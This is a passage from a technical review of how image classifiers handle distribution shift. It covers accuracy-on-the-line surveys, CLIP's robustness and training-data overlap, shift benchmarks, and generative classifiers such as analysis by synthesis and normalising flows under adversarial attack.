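The fourth combination, with LDA ahead in-distribution and logistic regression ahead out-of-distribution, almost never occurs. Noise favours LDA because it gives logistic regression more to memorise. A larger $B$ also tends to favour LDA, because a maximum-margin classifier keeps its weights small, and a feature with large values needs only a small weight to have a large effect. For LDA with unlimited data, the feature's scale doesn't matter, since the weight shrinks in proportion as the feature grows.

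Li, Kumar and Pathak conclude that neither method is better in general. They sort five real benchmarks into these regions by which classifier performed better on each, because they know of no direct way to measure $B$ or the noise variance in a set of photographs. It is therefore easier to use the diagrams to explain known results than to predict new ones.

The artificial problem suggests a second way a forward model could help, although nothing in the problem is physical. Part of the variation in a core feature may come from nuisance variables, as when a bird's apparent colour changes with the light. A model that accounts for the light removes that part and so lowers $\sigma$. If it lowered $\sigma$ from 0.6 to 0.15, the shortcut's relative weight in LDA would fall from 80% to 5%, even though the model contained no information about the shortcut. Li, Kumar and Pathak did not test this. The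 model of the light would also have to be accurate, because a poor correction could add variation to the core feature and increase the shortcut's weight.

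## Surveys of many trained classifiers

A physical model is worth building only if it handles distribution shift better than classifiers that contain no physics. Several groups have measured how well such classifiers do by testing dozens to thousands of them side by side. They collect models trained on the same task, often sorting images into the thousand ImageNet classes, and measure each model's accuracy on test images from the same distribution as the training set and on images from a different one. Each model is a point on a plot, with in-distribution accuracy on the horizontal axis and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy on the vertical axis. A model's effective robustness is its height above the line fitted to the ordinary models.

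### Many models on one line

Taori and colleagues tested their 204 models under 213 conditions, including seven natural shifts, which use unaltered photographs or video frames. Two of these are ImageNetV2, which other researchers collected by repeating the procedure used for the original ImageNet test set, and ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects against random backgrounds and from odd viewpoints. For the 78 standard models, in-distribution accuracy predicted OOD accuracy almost perfectly on ImageNetV2 ($r^2=1.00$) and nearly as well on ObjectNet ($r^2=0.95$). All 78 lost accuracy on ImageNetV2, although people do about equally well on the old and new test sets.

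Another 86 models included some measure against shift, such as training on distorted images or on images altered by an attacker. These measures gave little or no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. Most of the models above the line had trained on far more data, and they were only slightly above it. A network trained on 11,000 classes instead of 1,000 was 2.1 points above the line, and one trained on a billion Instagram pictures was 1.5 points above. A network trained on 300 million images from an internal Google collection was 0.2 points below.

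Taori and colleagues tested whether the quantity of data alone matters by cutting the ImageNet training set to as little as 1/32 of its size. The resulting models were less accurate but stayed on the same line relating in-distribution and OOD accuracy. Training on fewer classes had the same effect. So more data of the same kind raises OOD accuracy only as much as the line predicts, and any effective robustness must come from data of a different kind.

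*Accuracy on the Line* extends the survey to more than 3,000 models and to tasks well outside ImageNet. The table gives $R^2$, which is 1 when all the points lie on a line.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, ten classes) | A new test set, CIFAR-10.2 | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
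| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Rendered household objects (pose estimation) | New lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| Wildlife cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras at new locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras at new locations | 63 | 0.536 |

In the CIFAR-10 survey, old methods such as nearest neighbours, random forests and kernel machines fell on the same line as modern deep networks. A nearest-neighbour classifier works like the template classifier in the two-pixel example. A deep network is far more accurate, but it has no more effective robustness on these shifts. Changing a model's size, stopping its training early or giving it only 1% of the training set also moved it along the line but not above it.

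Higher accuracy than some network after the shift is therefore not enough to show that a physical classifier is more robust. If the classifier falls on the line, improving an ordinary network to the same in-distribution accuracy would have given the same OOD accuracy.

### Why a line appears

*Accuracy on the Line* offers a simple theoretical model in which the line can be derived. There are two classes, $y=-1$ and $y=+1$, and the inputs of each class are Gaussian with mean $y\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in every one of $d$ dimensions. The shift shrinks the mean by a factor $\alpha$, adds a push of size $\beta$ in a random direction $\Delta$, and multiplies the noise by $\gamma$. A linear classifier takes the sign of $\theta\cdot x$, where $\theta$ has length 1. Its in-distribution accuracy is $\Phi(\theta\cdot\mu/\sigma)$, and after the shift

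$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{out}})=\frac{\theta\cdot(\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta)}{\gamma\sigma}=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{in}})+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\theta\cdot\Delta$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ serves much the same purpose here as the logit. The first term is a straight line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. With $\alpha=0.7$ and $\gamma=1$, a 95% accurate classifier falls to 87.5% and an 80% accurate one falls to about 72%, regardless of how each got its weights.

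The second term would scatter the points, but it is tiny if $\theta$ is unrelated to $\Delta$, because two unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. $\theta\cdot\Delta$ is typically about $1/\sqrt d$, which is 0.003 for the 100,000 dimensions used in the simulation that accompanies the derivation.

A classifier can leave the line only if its weights contain information about the direction of the shift. The training set has none, so fitting it better will not help. *Accuracy on the Line* points out that pretraining on other data is one possible source. Knowledge of physics would be another, since an equation for how an image changes as the light fades describes $\Delta$. This is only an analogy, because the derivation covers linear classifiers and one type of shift, but it suggests that a physical model should help most when it describes a change for which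 no photographs exist.

Pretraining on ImageNet shifted the line for the wildlife cameras but not for the satellite images. *Accuracy on the Line* suggests that this is because ImageNet shows objects from many viewpoints, which helps when a camera is mounted at a new angle, whereas satellite images are always taken from directly overhead. This conjecture fits the derivation, but the paper does not test it.

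### Why CLIP is above the line

The first large exception was CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match 400 million pictures from the web with their captions. To classify a new picture, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. It loses about 6 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, compared with about 12 for typical ImageNet models.

CLIP differs from those models in many ways, so a scatter plot cannot show which difference matters. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) therefore trained models that differ in one respect at a time. They considered five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, its content, captions in training, phrases at test time, and the contrastive objective (the rule that rewards matching pairs and penalises mismatched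 ones).

To test the effect of the captions, they recovered the titles, descriptions and tags that Flickr users had attached to 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained the same kind of image network on these pictures, either with this text or with ordinary class labels. The models trained on text reached 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 48.7% for those trained on labels, but fell on roughly the same line. Starting from the language half of OpenAI's CLIP raised the accuracy but still gave no effective robustness.

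The reverse experiment kept the web pictures but removed the language. Fang and colleagues started with a network that had learned from 15 million Flickr photographs in YFCC, without their captions, by recognising altered copies of the same picture. They fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million photographs whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted test sets. CLIP, trained on the same 15 million photographs with all their captions, reached 37.9% and 19.9%. The two models had similar effective robustness, and both were well above the line for models trained on ImageNet.

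The contrastive objective also made little difference when the training pictures came from ImageNet. Fang and colleagues tried more than a hundred variants of the phrases, including random words. Some raised effective robustness, but only by making the classifier worse. For example, suppose a ten-class model is on the invented line from earlier, where a shift divides the odds of a right answer by three, and has 90% accuracy before the shift and 75% after it. If the model answers half of all questions at random, its accuracies fall to 50% and 42.5%. The line predicts 25% accuracy after the shift for a model with 50% before it, so the damaged model has gained 17.5 points of effective robustness. The phrases had about the same effect as adding random answers.

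The earlier experiments on smaller samples ruled out the size of the training set, so Fang and colleagues conclude that the content of the training data is the main cause. They describe the web data as more diverse, which is plausible, but their experiments vary the source of the images and do not measure diversity. The web data could also help by containing the test images or close copies of them.

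### Did the web data already contain the test?

ImageNet-Sketch consists of black-and-white sketches of the ImageNet classes. It is out-of-distribution for a model trained on ImageNet, which is mostly photographs, but the web contains many sketches. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) reports that 3.1% of the test sketches have near-duplicates in LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned web images, compared with 0.04% in the ImageNet training set.

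A CLIP model trained on a cleaned half of LAION correctly classified about 35% of the sketches that had no similar picture in the training data, and up to 69% of those with a duplicate. This is only a correlation, since sketches with many look-alikes on the web may also be easier to classify. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore removed the look-alikes from the training data and trained CLIP again.

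They measured the similarity of two pictures with an existing CLIP network, which turns each picture into a list of numbers that can be compared. For each test sketch, they found the most similar picture in the ImageNet training set and deleted every web picture that was more similar to the sketch. They also added the ImageNet training set to the web data. By this measure, the most similar picture to each test sketch in the new training set was exactly as similar as the one in ImageNet. The procedure deleted 8.3 million of about 201 million pictures.

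| Training data for CLIP | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pictures and ImageNet | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Without pictures close to the test sketches | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Without pictures close to any of six test sets | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. An ordinary ImageNet model with 68.3% in-distribution accuracy would be expected to reach roughly 14% on the sketches. Deleting the close matches reduced CLIP's lead over the line for ordinary ImageNet models from about 36 points to about 31, so these matches account for only around a seventh of its advantage.

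That rules out the simplest form of the objection, that CLIP has memorised the test images. But the training data still contained many sketches. For a test sketch of a dog, the procedure removed similar sketches of dogs and left sketches of cats and chairs. CLIP may have learned what sketches look like and combined this with what it learned from photographs of dogs. That would be useful, but it is different from classifying a kind of image absent from training.

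Mayilvahanan and colleagues explain why they did not measure how CLIP performs on kinds of images absent from its training data. For sketches, this would require deleting every sketch from the web data, which takes an almost perfect sketch detector and a decision about whether a tattoo or a drawing on a mug counts. For other test sets, such as difficult photographs, it is even less clear what to delete. "Out-of-distribution" therefore has no firm meaning for a model trained on the web, and we cannot tell from CLIP's position on the plot how example-based classifiers behave under conditions absent from their training data.

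This may not matter to someone who needs a working classifier. If pictures taken in snow exist, one can add them to the training data instead of modelling snow physically. Physical modelling compares more favourably where such data are scarce, as with labelled sonar echoes, which are much harder to find on the web than sketches or pictures of snowy streets.

### From artificial distortions to real shifts

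Much of the evidence for physical and generative classifiers comes from artificial distortions such as added noise, which are easy to produce and control. Taori and colleagues tested whether robustness to such distortions carries over to real shifts by computing effective robustness separately for 38 kinds of image corruption, for adversarial attacks, and for ImageNetV2. Among the non-standard models, average robustness to corruptions had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness on ImageNetV2, so it explained about 6% of the variation. For robustness to attacks, the correlation was −0.05.

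No single corruption consistently predicted robustness to the natural shifts either. Brightness changes and Gaussian blur were better predictors than most, but training a model on brighter or blurrier images did not give it substantial effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

ImageNetV2 is a severe test of whether robustness carries over, though. Its photographs differ from the original ones only through small changes in how people selected them, so there is no obvious reason why resistance to fog or blur should help. Results were better on ImageNet-R, which contains renditions of objects such as paintings and sculptures. Taori and colleagues found that a combination of DeepAugment and AugMix, two methods that train on heavily altered pictures, had 11.2 points of effective robustness there. One adversarially trained network had 22.7 points and was also 5.7 points more accurate on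 the renditions than the same network without the defence. The benefit may carry over because these training methods, like paintings and sculptures, greatly change an object's surface appearance.

Testing on images that differ from the training images in one way at a time makes it easier to see what carries over. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OOD-CV-v2*, collected photographs of ten kinds of object, such as cars, chairs and aeroplanes, and sorted them by what was unusual about them, such as a strange shape or an unexpected place. For occlusion, they instead pasted people, animals and plants over the objects. They fine-tuned a standard network, ResNet-50, on ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object, with and without AugMix and PixMix, related methods that blend the training pictures with altered images.

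| Test images | ResNet-50 | With AugMix | With PixMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.9% | 84.5% | 85.3% |
| Unusual weather | 71.5% | 74.5% | 75.6% |
| Unusual surroundings | 65.1% | 66.8% | 66.9% |
| Unusual texture | 67.6% | 67.1% | 67.9% |
| Unusual shape | 68.7% | 68.9% | 69.0% |
| Unusual pose | 76.1% | 76.2% | 76.0% |
| Occlusion | 58.5% | 59.7% | 59.8% |

PixMix gained 4.1 points in unusual weather, compared with 1.4 points on ordinary photographs. For shape and pose, the two methods gained almost nothing. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because such methods change an object's colours and textures but not its geometry. For example, blending existing pictures cannot show the back of a car to a network trained only on pictures of the fronts of cars. For this kind of shift, a three-dimensional model could supply information that the usual training methods do not.

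Two shifts together can also reduce accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects. Compared with ordinary photographs, accuracy was 7.8 points lower for an unusual pose and 18.8 points lower for unusual surroundings. If these losses added up, accuracy for photographs with both would be about 57%, but it was 43.5%. A test that varies one nuisance variable at a time, as most do, can therefore overstate how reliable a classifier would be outdoors, where a car may be both upside down and in the snow.

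### Rankings that change

If robustness were a single property of a classifier, the same models would come out ahead on every shifted dataset. Two versions of CLIP show that this is not so. They have the same architecture and almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, but one learned from OpenAI's private collection of web images and the other from LAION-400M. Mayilvahanan and colleagues list their results:

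| CLIP trained on | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's collection | 63.4% | 42.3% | 31.4% |
| LAION-400M | 62.9% | 49.4% | 21.6% |

ImageNet-A is a set of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. The LAION model is seven points better on sketches but ten points worse on these photographs, so which model is more robust depends on the shift.

The ranking of classifiers can also depend on how strong the shift is. CNS-Bench, a benchmark of generated images by Dünkel and colleagues, shows this by increasing each shift in small steps. For each of 100 ImageNet classes and 14 shifts, they trained a small add-on to an image generator that captures the difference between, for example, "a jeep" and "a jeep in heavy snow". Turning up the strength of the add-on produces more snow. They switched it off during the first quarter of generation, when the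 layout of the picture takes shape, so that the jeep mostly stays where it was. Eight of the shifts are styles, such as cartoon or tattoo, and six are weather or dust. An automatic filter then removed pictures in which the object was no longer recognisable, leaving about 192,000.

The table gives average accuracy over all 14 shifts for four of the models.

| Model | No shift | Strength 1.5 | Strength 2 | Strength 2.5 |
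|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91% | 85% | 80% | 72% |
| ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network | 93% | 89% | 85% | 79% |
| CLIP, large version | 88% | 87% | 86% | 83% |
| DINOv2, large version, trained without labels | 92% | 91% | 89% | 86% |

CLIP starts as the worst of the four but overtakes ConvNeXt between strengths 1.5 and 2. A test only in light snow would therefore favour ConvNeXt, even though CLIP does better in heavy snow. Dünkel and colleagues found similar changes in ranking within single shifts. A standard vision transformer (ViT) performed best under a slight painting style but worse than its rivals under a strong one. Rankings also changed with severity when they reduced the contrast of real ImageNet pictures, so the effect is not limited to generated images.

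The filter may favour CLIP and DINOv2, however, because it uses features from those networks to check whether an object is still recognisable, comparing the picture with its class name and with the unshifted original. Pictures that the two networks fail to recognise are therefore more likely to be removed. Dünkel and colleagues chose networks that were not trained on ImageNet to avoid helping ImageNet models, but this doesn't prevent a bias towards CLIP and DINOv2.

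CNS-Bench also shows that robustness is hard to attribute to a single design choice. Dünkel and colleagues divided each model's increase in errors under the shifts by the increase for AlexNet, an early deep network, so lower values are better. All the following models learned from the same ImageNet data and have similar numbers of parameters.

| Model | Type | Added errors relative to AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
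| VMamba | State-space model | 0.57 |
| DeiT3 | Transformer, modern training recipe | 0.61 |
| ConvNeXt | Convolutional, modern | 0.69 |
| ResNet-152 | Convolutional, older | 0.79 |
| ViT | Transformer, standard training recipe | 0.93 |

DeiT3 and ViT are both transformers of the same size, but the gap between them is the second largest in the table, after the one between VMamba and ViT. The training recipe seems to matter at least as much as the architecture. DeiT3 did better than ResNet-152 and ViT did worse, so whether transformers appear to have an advantage over ResNet-152 depends on which of the two is compared with it. Zhao and colleagues, using real photographs, found no significant difference in robustness between convolutional networks and transformers.

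Two findings about pretraining without labels appear to conflict but are compatible, because they use different measures. Dünkel and colleagues trained the same transformer on ImageNet in different ways and found that pretraining without labels reduced its relative added errors from 0.93 to between 0.64 and 0.73. Fang and colleagues found that contrastive pretraining on ImageNet, which also uses no labels, gave little or no effective robustness. Unlike effective robustness, relative added errors do not correct for in-distribution accuracy, and the transformers pretrained without labels were also four or five points more accurate on unshifted images. When Dünkel and colleagues did correct for in-distribution accuracy, in a comparison of models of different sizes, they found that it explained the apparent advantage of larger models.

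The newest networks in CNS-Bench are from 2023 and 2024, and the benchmark includes none of the large chat models that now accept images. Those models learn from even larger web collections, which makes it still harder to tell which test images are new to them.

### When the two accuracies move in opposite directions

*Accuracy on the Line* points out that when accuracy on shifted data rises in a straight line with in-distribution accuracy, the model that does best in-distribution is also the best choice for shifted data. This rule fails for some shifts. On the microscope slides from WILDS, where the test images come from a new hospital, models with 95% in-distribution accuracy had anywhere from 50% to 95% accuracy after the shift, and guessing would achieve 50%. The wide spread remained even after each network's accuracy was averaged over ten training runs from different random starting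 points. Strong data augmentation reduced the spread but did not remove it. On a dataset like this, a physical method may beat one trained network by twenty points only because that network was an unlucky choice.

Gaussian noise is a simpler case that shows how the better of two classifiers can become the worse one. In an invented example, classifier A uses a feature with class means at −1 and +1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Classifier B uses a weak but very consistent feature, with class means at −0.1 and +0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.04. The sensor then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to both features.

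| | No added noise | Equal noise on both features | Noise in proportion to each feature's own spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 97.7% | 96.8% | 84.1% |
| Classifier B | 99.4% | 68.8% | 89.4% |

Adding equal noise to every feature hardly affects A but obscures the feature that B relies on. When the noise instead doubles each feature's standard deviation (last column), B stays ahead. *Accuracy on the Line* reports the corresponding experiment on CIFAR-10. With equal noise on every pixel, in-distribution accuracy predicted OOD accuracy poorly ($R^2=0.44$). With noise that varied across the image as the pictures themselves do, $R^2$ rose to 0.93.

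Training can also raise accuracy on shifted images while lowering it on ordinary ones. Dünkel and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on an equal mixture of ImageNet and their own generated pictures. Its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 80.2% to 78.1%, while its accuracy on the real renditions of ImageNet-R rose from 27.3% to 37.6%. Gains from training on artificial shifts can therefore carry over to real ones, although this was a favourable test because most of the generated styles were taken from ImageNet-R. In the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, repainting the training pictures in artistic styles lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 2.7 points and raised it on objects with unusual textures by 0.7 points.

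Shortcut features probably produce the same pattern. In the artificial problem with a core feature and a shortcut, the classifier with the true $p(y\mid x)$ did better overall than the one that used only the core feature, but it would do worse if minority cases became common after training.

Surveys may underestimate how often classifiers give up in-distribution accuracy for robustness, because most published networks were tuned for high accuracy on the standard test set. A classifier that loses two points in-distribution but gains ten elsewhere would usually have been rejected before anyone tested it on shifted data. A physical classifier that ignores everything its equations do not describe, including useful shortcuts, could easily be of this kind.

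## Generative classifiers on small images

Almost all the classifiers in these surveys are discriminative, so the surveys cannot show whether modelling $p(x\mid y)$ makes a classifier more robust. For a few years, some of the best evidence that it does came from MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Most of the benefit disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose colour photographs are hardly larger. These generative classifiers contain no physics, but a render-and-compare system works in nearly the same way, with a physical renderer in place of a learned one.

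### Analysis by synthesis

*Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) introduces a classifier called analysis by synthesis (ABS). It contains ten variational autoencoders, one for each digit. Each autoencoder has an encoder network, which compresses an image into a code of eight numbers, and a decoder network, which turns the code back into an image. Schott and colleagues trained each autoencoder only on pictures of its own digit, with a penalty that keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution. The decoder for 3 can then draw many different 3s, depending on the code, but ideally nothing else.

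To classify a picture $x$, ABS searches for the code with which each decoder best reproduces it. The encoder could supply a code in one step, but it is an ordinary network that an attacker could fool, so ABS doesn't use it after training. Instead it tries 8,000 random codes for each digit and improves the best one with 50 steps of gradient descent. The score for digit $y$ is

$$\ell_y(x)=\max_z\left[-\frac{\lVert x-G_y(z)\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}-\frac{\lVert z\rVert^2}{2}\right]+\text{constant}$$

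where $G_y(z)$ is the image that the decoder draws from code $z$. The first term is the squared mismatch that a physical forward model would use, and the second makes unusual codes costly. The score approximates a lower bound on $\log p(x\mid y)$, and ABS picks the digit with the highest score. The search takes 80,000 trial drawings per picture. Any generative classifier needs one likelihood per class, so its cost grows in proportion to the number of classes, as *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) points out.

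The squared mismatch also limits what an attacker can do. Suppose the decoder for the true digit can get within a distance $d_y$ of the picture, and the decoder for a rival digit within $d_c$. Changing the picture by a distance $\epsilon$ changes each of these distances by at most $\epsilon$. If we ignore the penalty on the codes, ABS cannot switch to the rival while

$$\epsilon<\frac{d_c-d_y}{2}$$

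With the penalty included, Schott and colleagues calculated an average guaranteed distance of 0.69 on the test set, compared with 0.48 for an earlier defence. The guarantee holds against every attack, provided the search finds the best codes.

### Results against attacks

Schott and colleagues also ran many attacks and recorded the smallest change to each picture that fooled the classifier. They measured the change in three ways: its Euclidean length ($L_2$), the largest change to any one pixel on a scale from 0 to 1 ($L_\infty$), and the number of pixels changed ($L_0$). The table gives the median for each classifier, and higher values mean the classifier is harder to fool.

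| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | $L_2$ | $L_\infty$ | $L_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 1.1 | 0.08 | 9 |
| Ordinary network, black-and-white input | 98.5% | 0.9 | 0.34 | 11 |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 1.5 | 0.19 | 10 |
| Adversarially trained network | 98.8% | 1.4 | 0.34 | 4 |
| ABS | 99.0% | 2.3 | 0.23 | 22 |
| ABS, black-and-white input | 99.0% | 1.3 | 0.44 | 36 |

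The adversarially trained network, which was trained on attacked pictures, was the best defence known at the time. On each of the three measures, at least one of the two versions of ABS beats it, but neither version is best on all three. Much of the robustness in the $L_\infty$ column has little to do with generative modelling. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 removes most small changes, and this step alone makes the ordinary network as robust as the adversarially trained one on that measure.

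The results also depend on the threshold. When no pixel may change by more than 0.3, the adversarially trained network, whose training used changes of exactly this size, keeps 88% accuracy, and black-and-white ABS keeps 77%. Schott and colleagues note that a limit of 0.35 would have strongly favoured ABS.

A failed attack is only weak evidence of robustness, because a better attack may exist. The usual attacks need the gradient of the classifier's output, which makes them hard to use on ABS because its output comes from a search. Schott and colleagues estimated the gradients numerically, and also designed an attack for ABS that moves the picture towards the best drawing of a rival digit. The changes that made ABS misclassify a picture often left it looking, to a person, like something between two digits, whereas the changes that worked on the ordinary network were almost invisible.

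They also tested meaningless inputs, by altering random noise to try to make a classifier give some digit a probability of 90%. The ordinary and adversarially trained networks reached 90% on images that nobody would recognise as digits, but ABS did not. This is partly by design, since ABS adds a small constant to the evidence for every digit, which evens out the probabilities when no digit fits. But adding the same constant to the ordinary networks did not help them.

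### ABS on corrupted digits

These tests all measure adversarial robustness or OOD detection rather than accuracy under ordinary distribution shift. In *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) tested ABS on 15 corruptions of the MNIST test images. The table gives some of these corruptions.

| Change to the pictures | Ordinary network | ABS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Zigzag line drawn on top | 91.8% | 96.2% |
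| Impulse noise | 95.2% | 97.1% |
| Higher brightness | 97.3% | 98.1% |
| Motion blur | 93.7% | 82.5% |
| Digit moved sideways or up and down | 56.3% | 50.2% |
| Fog | 91.7% | 52.1% |
| Central vertical stripe inverted | 91.5% | 24.4% |
| Average of all 15 and the clean pictures | 91.2% | 82.5% |

ABS was nearly nine points worse on average, although its in-distribution accuracy was almost the same. It fails on the stripe much as the brightness model fails in haze. No decoder can reproduce an inverted stripe, so every digit fits badly, and the choice depends on which digit resembles the stripe. ABS probably often picks 1, which looks much like a bright vertical bar. A better forward model could correct some of these errors. For example, two extra variables for the digit's position would let the decoders fit a digit that has moved.

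The adversarially trained networks did no better, at 79% to 81%. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) also reports severe drops and no significant gain from ordinary adversarial training on this benchmark. On MNIST, robustness to adversarial attacks was a poor predictor of robustness to other changes.

### From digits to photographs

A preliminary version of ABS for CIFAR-10 reached only 54% accuracy. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, investigated why such models do so much worse on photographs. They used a normalising flow, an invertible network $f$ that turns an image into an equally long list of numbers with a simple distribution. Each class has its own Gaussian in this new space, and the likelihood is exact:

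$$\log p(x\mid y)=\log p\big(f(x)\mid y\big)+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

They trained the flow by maximum likelihood alone and in two variants that put extra weight on the class. In the better variant, only a small part of the new space has to separate the classes. The last column gives the number of bits needed to encode each colour value of a pixel with the model, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

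| Training | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood only | 96.9% | 56.8% | 3.47 |
| Extra weight on the class | 99.0% | 83.2% | 3.54 |
| Extra weight, separate part for the class | 99.3% | 84.0% | 3.53 |

The reason lies in what maximum likelihood rewards. The loss for an image and its label splits into two parts,

$$-\log p(x,y)=-\log p(x)-\log p(y\mid x)$$

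A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, so at 3.47 bits each the first part takes roughly 10,700 bits. (Fetaya and colleagues padded the images with extra channels, so the figure is not exactly comparable with other published figures.) A model that ignores the class and gives every label a probability of 1/10 needs $\log_2 10\approx 3.3$ bits for the second part. Learning the classes perfectly would therefore save 3.3 bits in 10,700, or about 0.001 bits per dimension, which is less than the rounding in the table. A slightly better model of grass or sky can save more. Confident errors about the class can add any number of bits, so keeping the classes close together is safer.

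The same thing happened with PixelCNN++, a model that predicts an image pixel by pixel. Its CIFAR-10 accuracy was 25.5% with plain training and 85.8% when Fetaya and colleagues multiplied the weight of the class term by a large constant. But its negative log-likelihood rose from 3.05 to 3.34 bits per dimension, an increase of about 890 bits per image. The calculation explains why an imperfect model may make little use of the class, although a perfect density model would still give the best possible classifier.

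### A nearly perfect density that fails

Fetaya and colleagues also prove that a model can be extremely close to the true density and still be easy to fool. Their construction has two equally common classes in a space of many dimensions. Here it is with invented numbers, in 3,072 dimensions:

| Region, by distance from the centre | True share of class 0 | True share of class 1 | Model's share of class 0 |
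|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in $10^{127}$ |
| 1 to 1.1 | The rest | None | The rest |
| 2 to 3 | None | The rest | None |

The model is exactly right about class 1. For class 0, it spreads the probability evenly over the whole ball of radius 1.1. Almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface, so the inner region gets only $1.1^{-3072}\approx10^{-127}$ of that probability. The true share is also tiny, so this error hardly affects the fit, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model and the truth is below 0.003 in either direction.

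A point in the inner region has a 99% probability of belonging to class 0, but the model assigns it to class 1 with near certainty. An attacker can change the model's prediction for almost any class 0 point by moving it inwards by about 0.1. This move raises the point's likelihood, so a detector that rejects unlikely inputs will accept it.

Ordinary distribution shift can cause the same failure without an attacker. If a change in lighting multiplied every input by 0.9, all of class 0 would move into the inner region, and the model would misclassify it. Maximum likelihood hardly penalises errors in regions where training data almost never fall, and a shifted test set may fall there. Fetaya and colleagues point out that their construction depends on the geometry of the data, so the failure need not occur with real photographs.

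### Blended images and photographic backgrounds

Fetaya and colleagues had the flow reject any image with too low a likelihood, so an attack had to change the class without triggering a rejection. The boundary attack starts from a real image of the wrong class and moves it step by step towards the image under attack. Within the permitted distance, it never succeeded on MNIST and always succeeded on CIFAR-10. A gradient-based attack avoided rejection 14% to 17% of the time on MNIST and 3% to 6% on CIFAR-10, so which dataset was easier to attack depended on the method.

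The boundary attack has to cross the region between two classes, so they examined that region directly by blending pairs of real images from different classes, $x_\alpha=\alpha x_1+(1-\alpha)x_0$, and computing the likelihood at 100 values of $\alpha$. On MNIST, the detector accepted all the blends for only 0.5% of pairs. The CIFAR-10 detector accepted all the blends for every one of 1,179 pairs, even though it rejected about 21% of real test images. The CIFAR-10 blends also had a slightly higher likelihood on average than the real images.

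To separate two of the many differences between MNIST and CIFAR-10, Fetaya and colleagues replaced the black background of the MNIST digits with grey CIFAR-10 photographs. The digits remain as easy to tell apart, but most of the information in the image is now unrelated to the class. With extra weight on the class, the flow still classified 98% of these pictures correctly, but its negative log-likelihood rose from 1.10 to 4.58 bits per dimension. Blends of two such pictures again received high likelihoods, as on CIFAR-10. This is good evidence that the failure comes from information unrelated to the class, and that high accuracy does not prevent it.

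### Higher likelihood for unfamiliar images

The detector also assumes that unfamiliar images get a low likelihood, an assumption that had already failed in simpler tests. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a flow on CIFAR-10, which shows animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. The CIFAR-10 test images took 3.46 bits per dimension to encode and the house numbers only 2.39, so the house numbers had the higher likelihood, by about 3,300 bits per image. A flow trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave MNIST digits a higher likelihood than clothing. Variational autoencoders and PixelCNN, the other two types of model they tried, had the same fault.

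Nalisnick and colleagues attribute this to the spread of the pixel values. House numbers have roughly the same average colours as CIFAR-10 but 11% to 21% less variance, so they "sit inside" the training data. Suppose a model treats an image's 3,072 values as independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. The average log-density of inputs with mean 0 and variance $s^2$ is $-3072\,s^2/2$ plus a constant. Inputs with a variance of 0.8 therefore have an average log-density about 440 bits higher than typical training data, regardless of what they show.

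The analysis is a rough approximation that applies most directly to a restricted kind of flow, but it correctly predicted that making images greyer would raise their likelihood. Images of a single flat colour scored even higher. Fog and dusk also reduce contrast, so a likelihood-based detector may accept a foggy photograph more readily than a clear one.

The classifier only compares the classes with each other, so a high $p(x)$ does not by itself cause a wrong classification. But the comparison can depend on a few bits out of thousands. A shift that changes the likelihood by hundreds of bits can then change the predicted class even if it affects the classes only slightly unequally.

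### Strengthening the class signal

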